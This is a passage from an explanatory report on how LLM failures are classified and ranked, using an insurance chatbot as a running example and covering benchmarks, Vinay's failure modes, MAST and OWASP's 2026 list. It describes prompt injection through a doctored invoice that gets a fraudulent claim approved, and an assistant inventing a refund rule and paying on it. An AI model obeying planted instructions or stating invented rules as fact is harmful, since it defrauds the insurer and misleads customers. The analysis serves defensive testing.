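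Zhang and colleagues' scheme puts A and C under the same heading, although they need different controls. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes outdated answers, which were once correct, from confabulations, which were never on record. An insurer could make the same distinction in its assistant's answers by keeping dated copies of its terms. The €250 excess would match last year's copy, while the 60-day refund would match none. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes outdated training data and search errors from hallucination.

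### Unfamiliar inputs and hallucination

As an example of an overlap, Kumar and Mishra say that OOD inputs make hallucination more likely, which can be tested. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombines parts of real names and terms to make 62,411 concepts that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Any information a model gives about such a concept is a hallucination. Across six widely used open models, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

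Jung and Gonen then compared these results with answers to the same questions about real concepts. The rates at which models declined to answer about non-existent concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with the rates for rare concepts and 0.306 with the rates for common ones. Models that are cautious about non-existent concepts therefore tend to be cautious about rare ones too, although this does not mean that the two kinds produce equally many hallucinations.

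Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and guessed more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess. If they are right, the insurer's assistant may be more likely to guess about a rarely sold policy than about one that never existed.

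In medical coding, however, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.04 between how often a medical concept occurs in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invent a code for it. Frequency in hospital records may differ from frequency in training data, so the result does not refute the overlap, but it suggests that an insurer should not check only the answers to unusual questions.

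### Loss of accuracy after rewording

Two experiments from 2026 measure sensitivity to wording and appear to give very different results. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of eight standard benchmarks in ways that kept the correct answers the same. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, they recorded how far each model's accuracy fell under the most damaging alteration of each type. The average falls, in percentage points, included:

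| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Typos harmed every model in the table more than paraphrases did. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions easier by standardising them. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but barely made it less sensitive. Its average fall under the most damaging word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

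*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. One language model reworded each problem about 20 times on average, and another discarded any version that changed the answer. Some rewordings made a problem more polite, told it as a story from an artist's point of view, or broke it into several questions. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of one set of school mathematics problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

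The two experiments' results differ largely because they score answers differently. Romanou and colleagues measure average accuracy under one alteration at a time, while Thakur and colleagues' lower figure counts only the questions for which a model gets every version right. A model that answers each wording correctly 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all of 20 wordings right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Average accuracy is closer to measuring one customer's risk of getting a wrong answer, while the stricter score is closer to measuring the chance that the insurer gives at least one wrong answer when many customers ask the same thing.

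### Shifts in users and over time

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied naturally occurring shifts. They took English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 and grouped them by date, type of user and place. In each of 192 settings, they fine-tuned a small model on one group's prompts and tested it on another's. They compared its answers with those of a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test group, using GPT-4o to judge which answer was better.

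| Shift | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won | Similarity of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later dates | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| Other types of user | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Other places | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96.

Seegmiller and Preum describe the average loss rate of 73% as a large drop in performance. The rate measures how often a model loses comparisons, not how accurate it is, so a model can have a high loss rate even if its answers are correct but slightly less helpful. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

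Monitoring only how much the inputs have changed can be misleading. Prompts from other types of user scored as more similar to the training prompts than later prompts did, yet the loss rate on them was twice as high. The test design may partly explain this, because in the comparisons over time both models trained on prompts from many of the same months, while in the comparisons between users they trained on different groups.

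### A new product line

Suppose the insurer begins to sell cover for electric bicycles. The assistant answers 90% of questions about old claims correctly, but only 70% of those about the new line. If the new line makes up a share *s* of all questions, overall accuracy is

0.9 · (1 − *s*) + 0.7 · *s* = 0.9 − 0.2*s*

| New line's share of questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 86% |
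| 30% | 84% |
| 40% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% |

The model is the same in every row. The difference between its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, a metric Kumar and Mishra list, stays at 20 points. Overall accuracy falls only because more customers ask about bicycles.

Whether the insurer notices depends on its monitoring protocol:

| Protocol | Result |
|---|---|
| Rerun the test questions written before the launch | About 90% every time, because none of them concerns bicycles |
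| Check a random sample of all answers, with an alarm below 85% | No reliable alarm until the new line exceeds 25% of questions |
| Track the share of questions about each product | Shows the new line's growth immediately, but not the errors |
| Check a separate sample for each product | Shows about 90% and 70% from the start |

Sampling each product separately doesn't have to take more work. If staff check 200 random answers when the new bicycle line makes up 10% of questions, only about 20 will concern bicycles. They would expect 14 of those to be correct, but could easily get anywhere from 10 to 18 by chance. The overall score of 88% would also be hard to distinguish from 90%. If they instead check 100 answers about each product, the bicycle score will probably fall between 61% and 79%, well below the score for old claims. Staff could track each product's share of questions to see when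 it needs its own sample.

Separate samples reveal failure C only if the people checking them use current terms. Published tests can also rely on outdated answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used benchmarks of factual accuracy and found that 24% to 64% of the reference answers to time-sensitive questions no longer matched the facts. An insurer with an old answer key would mark the old €250 excess as correct and penalise an assistant for giving the new one.

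### Robustness and general quality

Kumar and Mishra count factuality, safety and fairness as parts of robustness. Their interest in trust gives them reasons to define it this broadly, since a model is unsafe if attackers can manipulate it and unreliable if it contradicts itself. But the definition may leave "robust" meaning little more than "good". They also argue that improving one dimension can damage another. For example, training a model to be fairer may make it worse on unfamiliar inputs, and a developer who tested only fairness would miss this.

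Kumar and Mishra's definition of robustness is narrower than their list. The definition includes factuality only to the extent that a model maintains it "despite variations in inputs, contexts, or underlying data distributions", but the list sometimes omits this condition. For example, they include low accuracy on FOLIO, a set of difficult logic problems, under task-specific robustness, although a model can fail those problems without anyone altering them. Zhang and colleagues' narrower division has the same problem, because the first term of their formula is the error on unaltered inputs.

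*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) distinguishes hallucination, which concerns whether an output is grounded in a particular input, from robustness, which concerns whether behaviour stays stable when the input varies. This agrees with the strict sense of robustness, which excludes failure A.

Experimental evidence also counts against treating robustness as a separate property. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that should not affect the answer. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer every time. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On an easy task, judging whether film reviews were positive, models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer every time for 81% to 94% of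 the reviews. With random errors at the same accuracy, the second figure would have been only 33% to 54%. The researchers conclude that separate work on measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis.

Their own results contain exceptions, though. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed by one point in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was robust on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. Similarly, in Thakur and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3.3-8B solved 87.6% and 86.2% of the school mathematics problems as originally worded, but 27.6% and 15.2% in every wording. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also did not test strong attacks or shifts that change the meaning of a question. High accuracy on ordinary questions therefore gives the insurer little assurance against failure B or C.

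Measuring quality and robustness separately helps in choosing controls, even when a broad list such as Kumar and Mishra's determines what to test. One metric on their list measures robustness separately by subtracting the hallucination rate under ordinary conditions from the rate under stress. Like the accuracy ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use, it gives a perfect score to an assistant that invents rules equally often in both conditions, so the insurer would still need to check replies against the policy text.

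## Fifteen failure modes sorted by where in an application they arise

Neither an attacker's goal nor a dimension of robustness tells an engineer directly which part of the insurance assistant to repair. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, instead sorts failures by their place in an application. Vinay, of Microsoft Security Research, argues that reliability depends on the whole system, including its prompts, tools and budget, and lists 15 failure modes in three groups:

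| Group | Where the failure arises | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Inside the model, even when the prompt is correct | Hallucination; self-contradiction; planning that collapses or loops; overconfidence; failure to follow task constraints |
| Input and context | Before the model generates anything | Ambiguous or incomplete prompts; prompt injection; loss of earlier context; domain mismatch; conflicting instructions |
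| System and operational | After generation, in the surrounding software | Tool-invocation errors; failures of outside tools; communication breakdowns between agents; conflict with business rules; degradation from cost-cutting |

Vinay expects this grouping to make failures easier to diagnose and fix, since different people are likely to be responsible for each group. Whoever trains or chooses the model is likely responsible for reasoning failures, the developers who assemble its prompts for input failures, and the engineers who connect it to other software for operational failures. But the people responsible for a faulty part may not be able to repair it. For example, an insurer that rents a model from a supplier cannot stop it from hallucinating, though it can check the model's output. Vinay likewise recommends changing the system's design rather than only the model or the prompt.

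### Five of the modes

Vinay attributes hallucination to models producing likely text rather than true text. A person reading a chat may notice a false statement, but in an application with several stages, the next program uses it and nothing signals an error. Vinay therefore recommends checks between stages, such as comparing structured output with a fixed format or running the model again to see whether it gives the same answer.

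Overconfidence makes such errors harder to catch. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Vinay observes that language models rarely express uncertainty, so people and downstream programs treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy and skip verification. If the insurer's clerks review only the replies that sound unsure, they will miss failure A. A check that runs on every reply would not have this weakness.

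Prompt injection is in the input group because many applications add outside text directly to their own instructions. Vinay proposes a safe boundary between the two.

In domain mismatch, the input comes from a field the model knows poorly, and the answer is coherent but belongs to the wrong field. For example, a customer with marine cargo insurance might ask about "general average", a rule for sharing losses at sea, and the assistant might explain how to calculate a mean. For shifts of this kind, Vinay recommends monitoring how inputs change over time.

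Prompt injection and domain mismatch share a group, although only prompt injection has an attacker. This grouping makes sense for assigning responsibility, because the same developers decide what text reaches the model. It is less helpful for choosing controls, because a filter that removes planted instructions doesn't help the cargo customer, and adding more examples of marine insurance won't stop a doctored invoice. The two failures also need different tests. A random sample of customers' questions gives a fair estimate of how often domain mismatch occurs, but a realistic test for prompt injection needs adaptive attackers.

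A tool-invocation error occurs when the model calls a function that does not exist or supplies invalid arguments. Vinay separates this from the failure of an outside tool, where the call is correct but the service is down or has changed its format. Developers often confuse the two and look for the fault in the wrong program. An interface that accepts only known functions and valid arguments would stop many bad calls before they reach the tool.

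However, the model writes the faulty call, so a tool-invocation error arguably arises inside the model by Vinay's own definitions. Cost-cutting is similarly hard to place. If the insurer saves money by shortening the conversation history it sends to the model, the damage occurs before generation, and the same event also counts as loss of context. The groups partly reflect where a failure becomes visible rather than where it begins.

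### Placing failures A, B and C

Vinay recommends safeguards for applications in general rather than for each mode. Applied to the insurance assistant, they suggest the following:

| Failure | Closest mode | Group | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented refund rule | Hallucination | Reasoning | A check of the reply against the policy text before the customer sees it |
| B: hidden instruction | Prompt injection | Input and context | A boundary between uploaded text and instructions |
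| C: outdated excess | Conflict with business rules | System and operational | A check of the reply against a current record of the terms |

Failure C does not fit domain mismatch, which Vinay also calls distribution shift, because a question about the water-damage excess is neither unfamiliar nor specialised. It also fits none of the three kinds of drift that Vinay defines separately: version drift, where the supplier changes the model; data drift, where the inputs change; and behaviour drift, where the same prompt begins to produce different output. In failure C, the model, the questions and the answers all stay the same, so monitoring for drift would miss it.

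Failure A also conflicts with the insurer's business rules, and the assistant states the invented rule with too much confidence, so the failure fits three modes. Vinay does not say which mode takes precedence. The paper's abstract includes version drift among the 15 modes, but the list omits it.

### What Vinay takes from MAST

Nine of the 15 modes cite MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents share a task, perhaps with one planning and another checking the result. MAST has 14 modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Six of Vinay's modes use the name of a MAST mode in their descriptions:

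| Vinay's mode | Mode in MAST | Category in MAST | Share of failures in MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning that collapses or loops | Step repetition | System design | 15.7% |
| Failure to follow task constraints | Disobeying the task specification | System design | 11.8% |
| Conflicting instructions | Task derailment | Misalignment between agents | 7.4% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete prompts | Failure to ask for clarification | Misalignment between agents | 6.8% |
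| Loss of earlier context | Loss of conversation history | System design | 2.8% |
| Communication breakdowns | Conversation reset | Misalignment between agents | 2.2% |

Some modes fall into a different category in Vinay's taxonomy than in MAST. Cemri and colleagues treat step repetition as a system design problem, while Vinay places its origin in the model. If the assistant keeps rereading the same invoice, an engineer using MAST would first look at how the software assigns and ends tasks, whereas one using Vinay's groups would first suspect the model.

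The other three citations, under hallucination, self-contradiction and domain mismatch, do not match specific MAST modes. Cemri and colleagues deliberately excluded hallucination, so MAST cannot be used to estimate the frequency of failures like A.

The six borrowed modes make up just under half of the failures in MAST. Among the rest, the most common are a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action (13.2%) and failing to detect when to stop (12.4%), followed by incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%) and stopping too early (6.2%). Three rarer modes together make up about 4% (ignoring another agent's input, disobeying an assigned role and withholding information). Vinay recommends verification as a safeguard but does not list failed verification as a mode. An insurer working from Vinay's list could add a second model to check refunds without considering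 how that model might fail.

### How far annotators agree

Cemri and colleagues built MAST using grounded theory, deriving categories from their material instead of starting with a list. Six experts studied 150 traces (full logs of what the agents wrote and did). To test the categories, three annotators labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

Kappa measures how much better two annotators agree than they would by chance:

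κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two of the insurer's engineers each label 10 of the same 100 failures as hallucinations, and their labels match in 90 cases. Chance alone would produce about 82 matches (0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.44 despite the 90% agreement.

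By this standard, 0.88 is very high, though 15 traces is a small sample. Agreement was 0.79 on systems the researchers had not used to build the taxonomy. A language model they used as an annotator reached 0.77, which made it practical to label many more traces. The frequencies in MAST come from 1,642 traces.

Vinay's paper synthesises published research and has no comparable test. It does not report whether two people would assign the same failure to the same mode, or how often each mode occurs. People might disagree about Failure C, for example, which one engineer could reasonably classify as domain mismatch and another as a conflict with business rules.

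Relying on the literature can also distort which failures seem to matter. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Failures of outside tools and programming interfaces made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but only 2.8% of those in the literature, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub cases and 8.1% of those in the literature. Neither collection gives true frequencies, because a broken tool leaves an error message that a developer can report, while a poor plan may leave none. Still, outside-tool failures and agents' misuse of tools, which roughly match two of Vinay's 15 modes, accounted for 41% of the GitHub cases.

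Li and colleagues also found that people can use categories consistently only after practising with them and revising them. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. After the team rewrote its definitions and rules for borderline cases, two human annotators reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on what they were labelling.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) gave 12 models mathematical reasoning problems in 11 languages and had another model classify the errors. The study counted the failures before testing its categories. In that count, "compositional collapse", in which a model identified a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it, appeared to be the most common failure in every model.

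However, about half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category. The classifier tested the categories in a fixed order and kept the first match. When Beesetty tried every order, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26% to 76%. Anyone who sorts incident reports automatically in this way could change which failure appears most common by reordering the tests.

Native speakers then reviewed 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the classifier on whether an answer was wrong (κ = 0.93) but hardly at all on whether collapse was the reason (κ = 0.09). Two sets of human reviewers agreed with each other fairly well (κ = 0.66), so the category was usable. When Beesetty gave the same classifier model the human reviewers' instructions, its agreement with the second set rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The wording of the classifier's original instructions had caused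 most of the disagreement.

Beesetty also found that the Bengali and Chinese translations of some problems lacked an essential clause. The models had solved the problems as written, but the classifier labeled their answers as reasoning failures. In Vinay's terms, the fault was an incomplete prompt, so a developer who trusted the label would have tried to improve the wrong part of the system.

### Symptoms that appear after the cause

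The same confusion can arise within a single run, because an early error may stay hidden until a later step. Suppose the insurer's assistant can issue refunds through a payment tool that requires a code for the relevant rule. At step 4, the assistant invents the 60-day refund rule and writes it in its notes. At step 5, it calculates a €480 refund. At step 9, it calls the payment tool with the code "R60", and the tool rejects the call because that code does not exist.

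The error log now shows a tool-invocation error, which belongs to the system and operational group. An engineer who relies on the log might give the assistant a list of valid codes. That would stop the error, but next time the assistant could choose the code for goodwill payments, and the tool would pay out €480 under a rule that the insurer never had.

Annotation guidelines are meant to prevent this. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a set of agent runs with labelled anomalies, instructs annotators to mark the earlier unsupported assumption rather than the tool failure that reveals it. Li and colleagues likewise label the point where a defect entered if there is evidence for it, and otherwise the first visible sign. They also record who or what was responsible. The same failed call could result from an argument the agent invented, an outage at the tool's supplier, or a malformed reply from the tool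 that the agent did not check.

Papers also differ on which step counts as the cause of a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the failed run succeed. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. In the refund example, that is step 4. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead identifies the origin, the earliest point where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. The origin could be step 3, if the assistant searched the policy documents then and found no relevant passage. Choosing step 3 suggests improving the search, while choosing step 4 suggests checking the model's statements.

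### How accurately people and models find the failing step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues created Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent and step caused a failure, from 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In 2025, the best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

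Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of the shorter runs, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at this on the longer runs, which average 29 steps, finding the exact step in 39% of them. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer runs. All the scores for longer runs are multiples of 1/28, so the test probably included only 28 such runs, and small differences between models mean little.

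Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's internal activations can contain information about a failure that is missing from its answer. A simple classifier that used the activations of a small model, Qwen 7B, located the failing step in 48% of the shorter runs. When they asked the model directly, it was right at most 14% of the time.

Longer runs are also harder for people to diagnose. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the root cause. In one run, travel-planning agents recorded nightly lodging prices as two-night totals. A later check corrected a different mistake in the food and activity budget, but not the lodging total. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The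 paper's own method found the reference step in 24% of runs, compared with 13% for the best existing method. The full comparison used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stronger models might score higher.

Other groups report better human agreement. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators of coding agents' runs reached a kappa of 0.78 on the earliest decisive step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators of multi-agent systems reached a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible agent. These scores suggest that people can do the task fairly consistently when the runs and instructions suit it, though they are not directly comparable with a 40% rate of exact matches.

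Agreement alone does not show that a label marks the cause. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by restarting coding agents many times from different points in failed runs. The share of restarts that succeeded gave the agent's chance of success at each point. If a labelled step had caused the failure, that chance should have fallen at that step.

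Four leading models gave 188 answers labelling steps in 47 failed runs. At two-thirds of the labelled steps, the agent's expected success rate did not fall at all, and only seven answers named the step where it fell most. A human annotator who labelled 30 of the runs named that step in two of them. Restarting an agent at the point the measurements suggested raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a step a model had labelled lowered it slightly.

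But the method can miss an error that an agent makes consistently, because Shen and colleagues measure each step against what the same agent would usually do. If the insurance assistant invents the 60-day rule on every attempt, its chance of success is already close to zero before step 4, so inventing the rule doesn't lower it. The annotators in *TrajAudit* avoided this problem by replacing the suspected step with a corrected one, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the agent continue. The insurer could do the same by changing the assistant's note at step 4 to "no rule found for the seventh week" and seeing whether the assistant still tries to issue the refund.

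## The OWASP list of 2026, ranked by vote and by incidents

Once the insurer knows where failures arise, it still has to decide which to work on first. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks security risks in software built on language models in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. It also publishes a well-known list for web applications. The first edition of the LLM list came out in 2023 and the third in August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits the third edition to hundreds of AI security experts.

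| 2026 rank | Entry | Meaning | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Someone else's model, data or software brings in a weakness | 3 |
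| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the model or the data it learns from or searches | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing power or money without limit | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Output is wrong but credible enough for people or programs to act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or other material that the developer meant to hide | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
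| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search that finds documents for the model leaks them or returns manipulated results | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

A risk can drop in rank without becoming smaller. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told the security company ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent.

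OWASP's identifiers include the rank, so they change between editions. "LLM09" meant overreliance in 2023, misinformation in 2025 and vector weaknesses in 2026. An insurer that tags its incident reports with these codes has to record the edition year as well, or its yearly totals will mix unrelated failures.

The entries also describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a method of attack, disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a condition that makes other failures worse. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in the new edition that arranges the ten entries in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the centre. A single incident can pass through all three rings, and anyone counting incidents then has to choose which entry to count it under.

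The 2026 edition covers models used as components of an application. A separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers models that act through tools and keep a memory between sessions. The insurer needs both lists because its assistant can pass a claim on for payment.

### From overreliance to misinformation

OWASP's list first covered hallucination in 2023, under "Overreliance", an entry about people who trust a model's output without checking it. In 2025 OWASP replaced that entry with "Misinformation", which focuses on the output itself. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines misinformation as false or misleading information that appears credible. It names hallucination as a major cause, alongside biased training data and incomplete information, and treats overreliance as a related issue that makes the damage worse.

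One example in the 2025 entry is Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit over wrong information its chatbot gave travellers. In another, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure that it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed, and the company has to pay damages. OWASP points out that this requires no attacker. By the same reasoning, failure A belongs on a security list, although the NIST taxonomy of attacks leaves it out.

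The 2026 definition is wider. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it covers "incorrect, incomplete, unsupported, or misleading information" that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. "Unsupported" could include true answers that have no basis in the supplied passages. Because the definition includes workflows, it also covers errors that nobody reads. For example, if the assistant invents the 60-day refund rule, a payment program could pay out €480 because of it without any person believing the false rule.

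Eric thinks the new entry treats misinformation as a failure of the whole system rather than carelessness by its users. On that view, telling customers to double-check what the assistant writes is not enough to meet the insurer's responsibility.

### How OWASP combined the vote with the incidents

OWASP based its earlier editions on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 it also gathered records of 7,714 incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the records came from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. The project built classifiers to read them and found that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to sort.

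The ranking depends partly on how well those classifiers worked. Beesetty's study showed that a classifier's design can change which category appears most common. A kappa score comparing the classifiers with human readers would help show how far to trust OWASP's sorting, but ReversingLabs' account of the method doesn't include one.

The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders defend this weighting by saying that the list is a product of consensus, which a single noisy year of data should not override. They consider a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when its rankings by vote and by incidents differ widely.

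These weights do not determine the order until somebody puts votes and incident counts on a common scale. ReversingLabs and the security company Invicti, in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), report the weights but no formula. The results they report do appear to rule out the simplest one, a weighted average of ranks:

score = 0.75 · (rank in the vote) + 0.25 · (rank by incidents)

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. With the vote rank weighted at 0.75, the incident rank at 0.25, and lower scores better, it would score at least 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, it would score 2 and rank first, ahead of prompt injection.

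A formula that combines points rather than ranks could produce the actual order. If prompt injection received 100 points from the vote and 5 from the incidents, while disclosure received 70 and 80, their totals would be 76.25 and 72.5, and prompt injection would stay first. An entry with a large enough lead in the vote can keep its place almost regardless of the incidents. An insurer that wanted to give incidents half the weight would need the underlying scores to work out a new ranking.

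### Few recorded injections and many recorded errors

The rankings by vote and by incidents differed most for prompt injection and misinformation. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation was near the bottom in the vote and would have been near the top on incidents alone. It ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it says that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, since an insurer that blocks a doctored invoice usually has no incident to report. But several other things have to happen before an injection enters the count:

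recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that someone reports × share that the compilers include and label as injections

Strong defence lowers only the share that succeed. Two invented cases show how little the final count reveals:

| | Strong defence | Weak defence, attacks hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successes | 100 (1%) | 2,000 (20%) |
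| Noticed | 50 (50%) | 100 (5%) |
| Reported | 20 (40%) | 20 (20%) |
| Included and labelled as injections | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |

Attackers succeed 20 times as often in the second case, but both cases add ten incidents to the record.

Some evidence weakens the idea that strong defences explain the low count. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, reports that OWASP admits at the start of its guidance on prompt injection that no reliable prevention exists. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat most of the defences they tested.

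OWASP's explanation could still be right if most real attackers put in much less effort than those researchers did. It could also be right if defences work through containment, so that attacks manipulate the model but cause no damage worth recording.

A strong rival explanation is that some attacks go unnoticed. In failure B, the line is hidden and the approved claim looks like any other, so the insurer may never find out. In failure A, the customer has the false promise in writing and will complain when the insurer refuses to pay. This difference would explain both disagreements even if the insurer defended equally well against the two failures.

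Under-reporting probably matters too. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use, whereas the insurer built its own assistant. If it discovered the fraud, it might call the police or absorb the loss, and neither would create a database entry. New legislation may help only partly. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 11 September the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. But the Act governs products rather than how a company deploys an agent, so it would probably not reveal failure B.

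Labelling can also hide injections. If a planted instruction makes the assistant reveal another customer's file, a classifier that assigns one label per incident could record it as sensitive information disclosure rather than prompt injection. Disclosure and excessive agency both ranked high in the incident data, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

### The choice of databases

The mix of databases could change the ranking even if every record were accurate. Suppose that out of every 1,000 records, a vulnerability database has 60 injections and 20 cases of misinformation, while an AI-harm database has 10 and 400. Combining them in different proportions gives:

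| Vulnerability records | AI-harm records | Injections | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 100 | 295 | 138 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 480 |

Injection leads in the first collection and misinformation in the second, although both cover the same world. ReversingLabs does not report how many of OWASP's records came from each kind of database.

A public collection of similar size, which may overlap with OWASP's, shows how much the rules for inclusion matter. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a page on the Python software site PyPI, counts real attacks and misuse, disclosed vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers, and red-team findings as incidents. The collection also has an entry for each test in a tool that scans models for weaknesses. Failure A meets none of the four criteria, because nobody attacked or misused the assistant and nobody was testing it. The dataset's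 announcement, also titled *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, lists 7,725 entries in total and marks each as curated, reviewed or automatic. A researcher who counted only the curated entries could get yet another ranking.

OWASP discounts the low count for injection but largely accepts the high one for misinformation. The misinformation count may be too high if the AI-harm database relies on news reports, since reporters are likely to cover a chatbot's embarrassing mistake. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* goes further and concludes that the most expensive failures have no attacker. A count of incidents cannot show this, because it gives a three-hour nuisance the same weight as a million-euro loss. Mend.io, which sells software for checking AI-written code, argues more convincingly that security professionals may underrate failures without an attacker when they vote, because they are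 used to looking for attackers.

The defence effect is plausible but unproven. The insurer could test it by submitting 200 doctored invoices to its own assistant, written by testers who know its safeguards. If two get through, strong defence would help to explain an empty incident log. If 60 get through and staff notice none of them, the log is empty because attacks go undetected.

### Entries for the three example failures

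| Failure | Main entry | Related entry |
|---|---|---|
| A: invented refund rule | Misinformation | Excessive agency, if the assistant can pay the refund itself |
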